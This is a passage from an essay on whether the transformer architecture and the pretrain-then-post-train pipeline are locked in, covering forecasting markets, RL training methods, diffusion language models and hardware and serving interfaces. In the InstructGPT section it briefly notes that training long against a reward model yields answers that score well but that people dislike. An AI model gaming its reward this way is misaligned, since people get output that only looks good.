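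Spiro's list of repeated inventions is more useful here. It has 14 features that different research groups invented three to five times, including attention, normalisation and position information. If several groups arrived at attention independently, AI would probably have come to it even without the 2017 paper, and its success owes less to the kind of accident Arthur describes. However, these groups read one another's papers, so it's hard to say how independent they were. Under a stricter rule that requires different fields and no shared authors, Spiro still counts four inventions of attention.

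His broader claim, that AI architectures evolve by the same statistical laws as living things, has less support. He had no individual measurements for most species, so he generated artificial data from published summaries. The close match with fruit flies is therefore between real AI experiments and a reconstructed curve. He also concedes that any system built from modules might produce a curve of that shape.

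### When does a changed transformer stop being one?

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell that the transformer would keep its lead. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold market on the wager, the proposition is that "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on 1 January 2027 "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

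Rush expected to lose the bet. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he said that nothing important about the transformer's core had changed in its first five years. He also thought that developers planning very large models would avoid risky changes even if a better architecture existed. He took the bet partly because he was interested in S4, a forerunner of Mamba, and partly because he hoped that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new.

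Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland, in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, put almost the same question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Their forecasts and the prices on Manifold were:

| Question | Date | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, transformers lead on 1 January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% (13 forecasters) |
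| Metaculus, same question | 2025 | 90% (16 forecasters) |
| Metaculus, same question | November 2025 | 98% (19 forecasters) |
| Manifold, Rush and Frankle's wager | August 2025 | 56% |
| Manifold, same market | April 2026 | 64% |

The gap between 98 and 64 percent is odd, because every transformer is "transformer-like" and the wager should therefore be at least as likely to come out yes as the stricter Metaculus question. Both groups are small, and traders have little reason to tie up play money for months to correct a price. Some may also be unsure how the judges will interpret "transformer-like". The forecasts show which way opinion leans, but the exact numbers don't mean much.

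People have already had to interpret the term "transformer-like". One trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and Rush answered that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count.

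Other markets have tried to define the boundary:

- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It counts a model if attention does most of the work of mixing information between tokens, and it includes linear attention, which is a kind of running memory. The price was 44 percent in February 2026.
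- Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires a list of components, including self-attention with several heads, and allows listed modifications. The price was 63 percent in October 2025.
- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* accepts anything recognisable as a modified transformer. It excludes a design as different from transformers as they are from the recurrent networks before them. If the result is too close to call, the transformer wins.

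A Qwen3.8 model with three layers of Gated DeltaNet for each layer of full attention would be a transformer under the AGI market's definition if Gated DeltaNet counts as linear attention, which is how Tan and colleagues treat it. If only ordinary attention counted, three-quarters of the model's mixing layers would not qualify, and the model would not meet the definition. Nemotron 3 relies on Mamba layers, which Tan and colleagues put in a different family, although they explain that Mamba-2's calculation can take a form much like attention. The classification therefore depends on what researchers named a layer as well as on what the layer does.

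People who disagree about the state of the whole field may also be describing it at different levels. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Jaeho Seol calls today's AI a "structural monoculture" because developers use the transformer for text, pictures and sound alike. He doesn't count mixtures of experts as real variety, since the experts all have the same structure. Tan and colleagues looked at language models from the same period and found diversification. Seol is right that the same general kind of block is everywhere, but a model that combines attention with a running memory has parts with different structures, so by his own test there is more variety in 2026 than he allows.

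The 27 records from 2026 show how much the level of description matters. Here are the measures of dominance from earlier, applied to the same records at four levels of detail:

| Description of the design | Number of designs | Share of the most common | Herfindahl index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has attention layers | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Has attention only, or attention and running memory | 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.92 |
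| The four approaches to attention | 4 | 33% | 0.27 | 1.95 |
| The exact mix of layers | 16 | 19% | 0.09 | 3.70 |

With a threshold of 50 percent, language models have a dominant design under the first two descriptions but not the last two. Someone can therefore argue that AI has settled by choosing a broad description, or that it hasn't by choosing a narrow one.

Whether the incumbent is locked in also depends on how it is defined. Full attention in every layer was not locked in, because most developers in the inventory moved away from it within about three years. However, no developer in the inventory has stopped using attention layers altogether. That could mean lock-in, or it could mean that models still need to look up exact details and attention is the best way to do so. An equal-compute test could help distinguish these explanations, but it would need large models with no attention.

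The wager is therefore unlikely to settle much. Less than three months before it is due, all the strong open models still have attention layers, which favours Frankle. But the leading closed models matter most for the state of the art, and the judges may know little about them beyond what the companies call them. Frankle could also win under quite different outcomes, from almost no change since 2017 to models with attention in only one layer in eight.

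A better forecast would name the property that matters instead of using the word "transformer", so it would be useful whether or not people still called the models transformers. For example, someone who wants to know whether long inputs will stay expensive could ask how much data a leading model will store for each additional token.

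## Pretraining followed by post-training

A forecast that the training pipeline will last has the same problem as a forecast about "transformers", because developers have changed most of the pipeline's parts since 2022 and kept its name. At least five parts could change separately:

| Part | InstructGPT, 2022 | Common practice, 2026 | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text by people | Text by people and by models | A system's own experience |
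| Pretraining objective | Predict the next token | Predict the next token, or fill in hidden ones | Predict an abstract summary |
| Order of stages | Pretraining, SFT, RL | Pretraining, mid-training, SFT, RL | No separate stages |
| Source of the signal in RL | Human ratings | Ratings and automatic checks | Measured effects in the world |
| When learning stops | Before release | Usually before release | Never |

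### From ratings to checked answers

In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT model in two stages, pretraining it on books and then fine-tuning a separate copy for each task, such as answering exam questions. GPT-3 could do many tasks without the second stage when given a few examples in its input. OpenAI brought the second stage back with InstructGPT, this time to make one model follow all kinds of instructions.

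For InstructGPT, people compared answers to the same request, and a second network called a reward model learned to predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model only approximates people's preferences, so long training against it tends to produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

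In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer directly, by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on the code. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made this kind of training popular. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer's reward R becomes:

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

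If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage, A, of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. For the final R1, DeepSeek put supervised fine-tuning back, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

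Post-training can closely resemble pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which the model answers questions, the developer discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. The main difference is that the model wrote the training text itself.

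Automatic checks haven't replaced ratings altogether, because a computer can test whether a program runs more easily than whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

### How much computation each stage gets

Developers have published only a few figures for how they divide computation between stages:

| Model | Date | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Post-training used less than 2% as much as pretraining |
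| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 147,000 further chip-hours, or 5% of V3's total |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL used about as much as pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About three-quarters of the total came after the original base model |

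The DeepSeek figures, which are the easiest to compare, rose from 0.2 percent to more than 10 percent in a year. The others are rougher. xAI's figure for Grok 4 comes from a chart in its launch presentation. The figure for Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, comes from an employee's post and includes Cursor's further pretraining of another company's base model. Chip-hours also overstate the arithmetic done in reinforcement learning, because chips usually run below capacity while a model generates its answers.

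Pretraining has grown too, even as post-training's share has risen. In a well-known 2022 result, the best use of a fixed training budget was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recent production systems use hundreds or thousands, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a larger one.

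### The stage in the middle

Mid-training shows how easily developers can add a stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on second-hand evidence, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. A year later, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) already described mid-training as a vital stage.

The selected data usually contain more code, science and worked reasoning than general web text. As *ReMiT* (2026) explains, developers also reduce the size of each gradient descent step from a steady value to nearly zero, which helps the model keep what it learns from the better data. The model is typically still trained to predict the next token.

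Mid-training is small compared with pretraining, but it can still determine whether the next stage works. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the developers used about 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in mid-training, which is less than 2 percent as many. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama models were originally poorly suited to reinforcement learning, and that OctoThinker's two-part mid-training brought them up to the level of Qwen models in mathematics.

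Developers can insert stages like this because the model itself serves as an interface. Each stage takes a set of parameters and returns a set of the same size and layout, so the team that runs reinforcement learning needn't know how many stages came before. But the OctoThinker result also shows that two base models with the same layout may respond very differently to the same post-training, so the outcome of a stage still depends on the earlier ones.

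### Reinforcement learning moves earlier

Some researchers have moved reinforcement learning into pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task. The model reasons about what comes next and earns a reward if its guess matches the real text, so any text can supply checkable answers. The model's predictions kept improving as training compute increased. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025), from Tencent, presents a similar idea.

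*RLP* (2025) uses a finer reward, which depends on how much a thought helps to predict the text that follows:

reward = log P(next token | text and thought) − log P(next token | text)

If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69. The reward is zero if the thought leaves the probability unchanged and negative if it lowers it. Adding this method to the last phase of pretraining raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight mathematics and science tests by 19 percent.

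*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* criticises Dong and colleagues' method for using excessive resources and needing a base model that can already reason. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from every token in a single pass through a text. If it instead wrote eight thoughts of 500 tokens each before one prediction, it would have to generate 4,000 tokens to learn from one. The need for a good base model matters more for the pipeline, because it means ordinary prediction still has to come first. *RLP* also started from a pretrained model.

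### Filling in many words at once

Diffusion language models change the pretraining objective. Most language models generate one token at a time, but a diffusion model starts with a block of placeholders and fills in or refines many of them at once, over several passes. Most diffusion language models are still transformers, and the main change to attention is that each token can also attend to later tokens.

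Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, give the objective for the most common kind. Training hides each token of a text with probability t, and the model predicts the hidden ones from those still visible:

L(θ) = −average of [(1/t) × Σ log P(x_i | visible tokens; θ)]

The sum covers only the hidden positions, and t varies at random between 0 and 1. When t is 0.5, about half the tokens are hidden and each counts double. When t is 0.1, about a tenth are hidden and each counts ten times, so texts with few hidden tokens have the same weight on average as texts with many.

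The largest diffusion models with published details come from Ant Group and its academic partners. Bie, Cao and colleagues converted two next-token models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, into diffusion models in *LLaDA2.0* (2025). They treated next-token prediction as diffusion with a block size of one, and gradually enlarged the block to 4, 32, 64 and then 4,096 tokens. After training for a long time at that size, they shrank the block again so the models would run faster. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Six months later, *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) still cited the 100-billion-parameter model as its example of diffusion at large scale.

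| Diffusion model | Parameters | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-flash | 100 billion | Converted from Ling-flash-2.0 | Average score of 73.2, against 72.2 for Ling-flash-2.0 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 16 billion | Converted from Ling-mini-2.0 | Average score of 64.3, against 65.8 for Ling-mini-2.0 |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | 30 billion | Pretrained from scratch | Close to Qwen3 on several tests |
| DiffusionGemma | 25 billion | Converted from Gemma 4 | Over three times as fast as Gemma 4, with lower quality |

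Ling-flash-2.0 is a fairer comparison for the larger model than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has less than a third as many parameters. Bie and colleagues emphasise that the larger model matched Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 73.6. The averages also hide some losses by the smaller model, which fell well behind Ling-mini-2.0 on logic puzzles (64 against 80) and on the 2025 AIME (37 against 48).

A diffusion model converted from a next-token model might owe most of its ability to the earlier training. LLaDA MoE v2 is better evidence for diffusion itself, because Zhu and colleagues pretrained it from random parameters. They used 23.5 trillion tokens, about 65 percent as many as Qwen3 was trained on. They then post-trained it with only supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen3 also had reinforcement learning.

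Changing the objective forced them to retune other choices. For a run of 10^20 operations, the best batch size was 3.4 million tokens, while a formula from next-token models gave 1.0 million. This is probably because the model learns only from hidden tokens, about half the total. They also found that diffusion models benefit from somewhat more data relative to computation per token. They kept gradient descent, the transformer with its experts, and the order of the stages.

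Researchers disagree about how well diffusion language models scale. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extrapolates that their error would stay higher than that of next-token models even with unlimited computation, because the diffusion objective is only an upper bound on the true prediction error. But in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model matched the trend of DeepSeek's next-token models. That comparison is inconclusive because the models used different data and tokenisers. Even if the diffusion bound does stay higher, the models' writing may not be worse.

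Google also released a diffusion model, which *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced in June as up to four times as fast as ordinary generation. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026), converting Gemma 4 into this model used less than 10 percent of Gemma 4's training tokens, in a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. The model finalizes about 20 tokens per pass, so a block of 256 takes roughly 13 passes. It can still write one token at a time with only slightly worse results.

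In Google's tests, DiffusionGemma produced 1,107 tokens a second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 model of the same size, but it scored lower on all six quality tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. The speed depends on the number of users. With one user, an ordinary model leaves much of the chip idle, and diffusion uses that spare capacity. A busy cloud service has little spare capacity, so diffusion can cost more there.

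In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found DiffusionGemma about as accurate as Gemma 4 on the tasks they could score, though with only 686 prompts they could easily have missed a small difference. They also found that DiffusionGemma still tends to settle earlier words before later ones.

Converting a model to generate text differently can take very little compute. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) froze four existing models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained small add-on components that made up about 5 percent of each converted model. Each conversion took at most four hours on one chip. The converted models kept much of their knowledge, although a gap in quality remained. If a developer can change how a model generates text this quickly while keeping much of its knowledge, next-token prediction is probably not the core of the pipeline.

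### Learning from experience

The best-known proposal to replace the pipeline is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that high-quality human data are running out, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries people haven't made. Human ratings have a similar limit, because the system can't learn a strategy that an expert wrongly dismisses before anyone tries it.

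They want systems to learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after an action. A health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The user would still set the goal and could correct the choice of measurements.

Their main recent example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how far a system can go beyond its human examples, but AlphaProof still started from them. DeepMind had also pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, so the system went through both pretraining and post-training, as ordinary models do.

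Silver left DeepMind to build a system that learns without human data. In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he called human data a useful shortcut, like fossil fuel, and compared self-learning to a renewable source. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion by April 2026, without an established commercial product. The company has since chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). It has also hired six people as "cofounders", according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). The investment shows that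 some people take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

One objection is that real-world feedback is slow. A health assistant that waits a month to see whether its advice worked gets 12 results a year from each user, or 12 million from a million users. Pretraining gets trillions of signals from text that already exists. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved beyond games and simulations to open-ended problems. They think that systems that use computers and reason in language can now do so, but those abilities came largely from pretraining on human data.

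### Predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what models predict. A video of a tree in the wind contains thousands of leaf movements that nobody could foresee, and a model that tries to predict every pixel spends most of its effort on them. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part instead:

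error = distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y)

Here x is the visible part and y the hidden part. The encoders E and E′ turn each part into a list of numbers, and P predicts the second list from the first. The encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the tree. They could also make the error zero by giving every input the same list, so researchers need extra rules to prevent this. One common rule is to make E′ a copy of E that is updated slowly.

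Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) is the most developed test of this idea on robots. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then added a predictor and trained that on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm could then pick up and place objects in laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. The system chose each movement by predicting the summary that would follow from each option and comparing it with the summary of a goal picture.

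V-JEPA 2 changes the training objective but keeps much of the pipeline, with a long stage of prediction followed by a short stage for a particular use. Its videos are also mostly human data in a broad sense, because people chose what to film. Defenders of language models can argue that text has little of the problem LeCun describes, because writers already omit most details, such as individual leaves, and a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. JEPA models have done well on video, but none has shown the general abilities of a leading language model.

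LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that works on such models. But some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

### Learning after release

A developer usually stops changing a model's parameters before release. Rich Sutton rejects this practice in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed. "All learning is continual," he says, and he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations. They also call relying on synthetic data a big mistake. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek,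 who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, likewise told an interviewer that people have no separate learning mode.

Two technical problems stand in the way. A network that learns something new may forget what it knew, and after many rounds of training it may also lose the ability to learn. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in 2024 with a long series of tasks that each required telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from as much as 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backprop, repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random values. Sutton now says the ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable" as well. That claim goes beyond the 2024 experiments, which were about the loss of learning ability in small networks.

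Developers also have practical reasons to stop training a model. They test it before release, and later learning could make the results out of date. A model that learned from one customer's documents might also reveal them to another.

Some products already learn in a limited way after release. In September 2025, Cursor described retraining its editor's code-suggestion model several times a day, using reinforcement learning on whether users accepted the suggestions. The reward was grounded in roughly Silver and Sutton's sense, though it measured only one narrow action. Their definition of learning also includes adapting to feedback within the current text without changing the parameters. By that definition, a chatbot that keeps notes about its user has already begun to learn from experience.

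### What is core in the pipeline

Removing one part at a time, as with networks and search programs, points fairly clearly to learning by predicting a huge amount of human data as the part that stays. R1-Zero did without supervised fine-tuning, LLaDA MoE v2 did without reinforcement learning, and diffusion models do without next-token prediction, but all of them still learned this way. No leading general-purpose system is known to have skipped that step.

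Pretraining comes first partly because it makes right answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find. Suppose a network with random parameters chooses among 50,000 tokens, and the right answer to a question is three tokens long. Its chance of guessing the answer is about 1 in 125 trillion, so almost every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Go doesn't have this problem, because two players who choose legal moves at random still produce a winner.

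A model can still depend on human data indirectly when other models produce much of its training text. More than half of the pretraining mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) was text that other models had written or rewritten, but those models had learned from human text.

The order of the stages is much less secure, and it could vanish gradually. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and that there can be several such phases. Developers have already put instructions into midtraining and experimented with reinforcement learning in pretraining. *ReMiT* uses a model that has been through reinforcement learning to guide the midtraining of the next one, so part of the sequence becomes a loop. Developers could keep mixing the phases until a model trained on its own answers from the first week and kept learning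 after release. The two stages would then be gone, though no single step would have looked like a new approach. People would probably still say "pretraining", just as they kept saying "transformer" after OpenAI dropped half of the original design.

Dropping human data would be a more obvious change. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself, much as a language model goes from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A language model trained without human data would have a new core even if it were still a transformer trained by gradient descent.

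## What holds a level in place and what could loosen it

How hard a level is to replace also depends on what others have built around the model. Chips, applications and the programs that run models for users all connect to a model through interfaces. In Murmann and Frenken's map, the component with the highest pleiotropy was an interface, which affected all nine functions. The hardest part of AI to change may therefore be an interface rather than any of the four levels.

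A fixed interface can protect the design behind it or make that design easier to replace, depending on whether other designs also fit it. The screw socket for light bulbs dates from the 1880s. LED lamps fit the same socket as filament bulbs, so households could switch to a lamp with a different operational principle without rewiring. If LED lamps had needed a new socket, filament bulbs would probably have lasted longer on the market.

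Three interfaces in AI are candidates:

| Interface | Designs that fit | Designs that fit badly | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix multiplication | Transformers, Mamba-2, diffusion models | Spiking networks, decision trees, hand-written rules | Neural networks |
| Text tokens in and out | Almost any system that handles language | Systems that never learned from human text | Pretraining on human text, loosely |
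| Serving software that stores keys and values | Full and sparse attention | Running memory | The transformer, for now |

### Matrix multiplication and the hardware lottery

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results. The multiplication is called "dense" when every number in the matrix takes part. Matrix multiplication suits modern chips because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory.

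For example, multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations and moves about 100 megabytes of data, which is more than 1,300 operations per byte. Adding the same two matrices takes one operation for every six bytes. NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The multiplication can therefore use most of the chip's capacity, while the addition would use less than a tenth of a percent. A design built mostly from operations like the addition will be slow on this chip, even if the idea behind it is good.

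Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognising images. It puts units into small groups and uses repeated voting to work out which parts belong to the same object. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips made for matrix multiplication. Hooker worries that researchers drop good ideas because a poor fit with the hardware can make them look like failures.

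Designers can also change an idea until it fits the chip. The first version of Mamba updated its running memory with calculations that the chip's matrix units couldn't do. Mamba-2's designers simplified how the memory decays, which let them rewrite most of the work as matrix multiplication. The new core layer ran two to eight times as fast as the original. The chips influenced the design but didn't prevent a rival to the transformer from emerging.

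*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised hardware could favour transformers and hold back text diffusion. This is a weak example, because most diffusion language models are transformers and use the same operations. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues more broadly that the economics of these chips made the transformer the easy choice, and that researchers mistook this for a discovery about intelligence. LSTMs also consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but the transformer suited the chips better because it could process all positions of a text at once. Nobody knows what LSTMs could have done on chips designed for them, so we can't tell whether the transformer's advantage was luck.

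Matrix multiplication therefore protects neural networks from replacement much more than it protects the transformer. A decision tree sends each case down its own path, and a spiking network computes only where a unit fires, so neither makes good use of a chip that multiplies large blocks of numbers. Gradient descent is less protected than neural networks, because evolution strategies also run the model forwards and need the same multiplications.

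### A chip for transformers only

In 2024 the chip company Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, not LSTMs or older kinds of image network. Etched said its chips would be "useless" if state-space models such as Mamba, or any other design, replaced the transformer.

Etched argued that flexibility takes up space on a chip. It calculated that the circuits for matrix multiplication use only about 3 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Much of the rest is memory and wiring that any chip needs, but a chip built for a single design can do without many of the circuits that control the timing of operations. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s.

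Etched also argued that such chips had become affordable. A custom chip costs $50–100 million to develop, so a 1 percent saving on a model that costs $10 billion to run would pay for one. Etched cited the hardware lottery and called the arrival of such chips "the point of no return", because any rival architecture would have to run faster on general chips than transformers did on Sohu. This is Arthur's mechanism again, since more transformers would justify better transformer chips, which would make transformers cheaper and attract more developers.

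Two years later, in June 2026, Etched (2026) announced a working chip and more than $1 billion in signed contracts. It said its systems were running Mamba as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and could support "models of all shapes". Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) attributes the chip's performance to lower-voltage circuits and a fast pool of memory shared between chips. Both would help almost any large neural network. According to Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Etched, the company first bet on transformers, then broadened its plan to running models in general as the market changed.

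This is fairly good evidence against lock-in at the level of the transformer, because few companies had more to gain from such lock-in. A chip takes years to bring to production, so its designers need to build in something that will stay fixed for longer. Matrix multiplication has stayed fixed for long enough, but attention changed between the two announcements, as Qwen's developers adopted running memory in most layers and DeepSeek's adopted sparse attention. The frequent changes in attention probably made it harder for anyone to build it into hardware.

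The evidence is limited. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* notes that Etched had released no independent test results when the article was published. A chip that can run Mamba could still run transformers much faster, which would still favour transformers, though less visibly. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) reports that at least one customer, the trading firm Jane Street, has a rack working in its data centre. But these systems only run trained models, and developers still train on more general chips.

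### Text in, text out

Applications send a model text and get text back, so a provider can change the model's design without its customers having to change much. If the provider switched to a diffusion model, an application might only have to handle answers that arrive in blocks instead of word by word. This interface makes the transformer easier to replace, as the light socket does for the bulb.

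The interface gives some protection to pretraining on human text. A system that had learned only from its own experience would still need some way to learn from people what the words in a customer's request mean. The protection is weak because the interface doesn't determine how much human text the system needs, or when in training it needs it.

Text and tokens are slightly different interfaces. Customers pay by the token, but their programs send ordinary characters, which a tokeniser on the provider's side splits into tokens. The Byte Latent Transformer, a 2024 design from Meta, has no fixed vocabulary and groups the raw characters as it reads them. Customers would hardly notice such a change except in their bills. It would affect engineers more, because the table that turns tokens into numbers has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a developer who changes the tokeniser can't simply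 copy that table from an old model.

Because models also take in pictures and sound as tokens, engineers need only add a converter at the edge of the model to handle a new kind of data. This favours any design that reads sequences, including Mamba, over systems with a different structure for each sense, such as the one Seol recommends in *The Giant Hippocampus*. The parts of that system would still communicate through standard interfaces, so his proposal would replace one fixed interface with several.

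### The software that serves models

A server that runs a model for thousands of people has to store what the model has read in each conversation. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to serve models, save a lot of work by relying on attention's separate entry of keys and values for each token, which a running memory lacks:

- **Prefix caching.** Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. If two requests share their first 6,500 tokens, the server computes those entries once and reuses them. With a running memory, it needs a copy of the whole table as it stood at the end of the shared text. If it saves a copy every 1,000 tokens, it can start from token 6,000 and has to process the other 500 again.
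- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts three out of five, the server deletes the entries for the last two. A running memory has already mixed those two into its table, so the server must restore an earlier copy.
- **Low-precision storage.** Servers round stored numbers to save space. Rounding a key affects one entry, but an error in a running memory can carry over into every later update.

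MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* listed these three problems with linear attention when the company returned to full attention in 2025. In theory, linear attention needs less computation and memory once a text is longer than a few thousand tokens. According to LMSYS (2025), the group behind SGLang, the practical saving is smaller because in many of these designs the speed of moving data limits the chip even during training, leaving much of its capacity for arithmetic idle. In *MiniMax M2*, the engineer tscholak reports that his team spent an afternoon finding compatible versions of the basic software, then found that the serving software lacked prefix caching and speculative decoding for such models.

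Prefix caching also matters for training, as Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* points out for coding models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times from the same files. If 16 attempts share 50,000 tokens of code, the server processes 50,000 tokens with prefix caching and 800,000 without it.

MiniMax's next design suggests that the software does influence what developers build. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, M3 selects which blocks of tokens to read but still stores their keys and values in the ordinary, uncompressed form, which avoids the problem with prefix caching. vLLM supported the model on the day it was released, with prefix caching and speculative decoding.

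The interface therefore protects attention that stores separate entries, at least in some layers, but not full attention, gradient descent or the order of the training stages. The protection also looks temporary. MiniMax called all three problems solvable, and Raschka describes them as limits of current implementations rather than the designs. vLLM already supported Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with running memory, in September 2025, and a third of the 2026 records in Tan and colleagues' inventory are such hybrids.

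MiniMax also had a reason other than software. Raschka reports a test on texts of 128,000 tokens in which full attention scored 90 and a version with local attention scored 72, a gap that a software update would not close.

### Converting a trained model

Developers can sometimes change a design without starting again, by replacing the attention layers in a trained transformer and training the result for a short time. This works partly because attention holds a small share of what the model has learned. In Qwen3-14B, a transformer from Alibaba, the attention layers contain about 17 percent of the parameters and the feed-forward layers about 72 percent. The rest are mostly in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

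In October 2025 the start-up Manifest AI converted Qwen3-14B into Brumby-14B, which has a running memory in every layer and no attention. The conversion took 60 hours on 32 H100 chips, at a stated cost of $4,000. Manifest published these scores:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Brumby-14B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84 | 88 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 54 | 62 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78 | 71 |
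| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 55 | 36 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 75 | 57 |

The change in Brumby's average score doesn't show how much the results differed between tests. Brumby gained in mathematics, perhaps because of the text used in the conversion, but lost about a third of its score on the harder knowledge test. Longer training might recover some of that loss, or the new layers might be worse at this kind of test.

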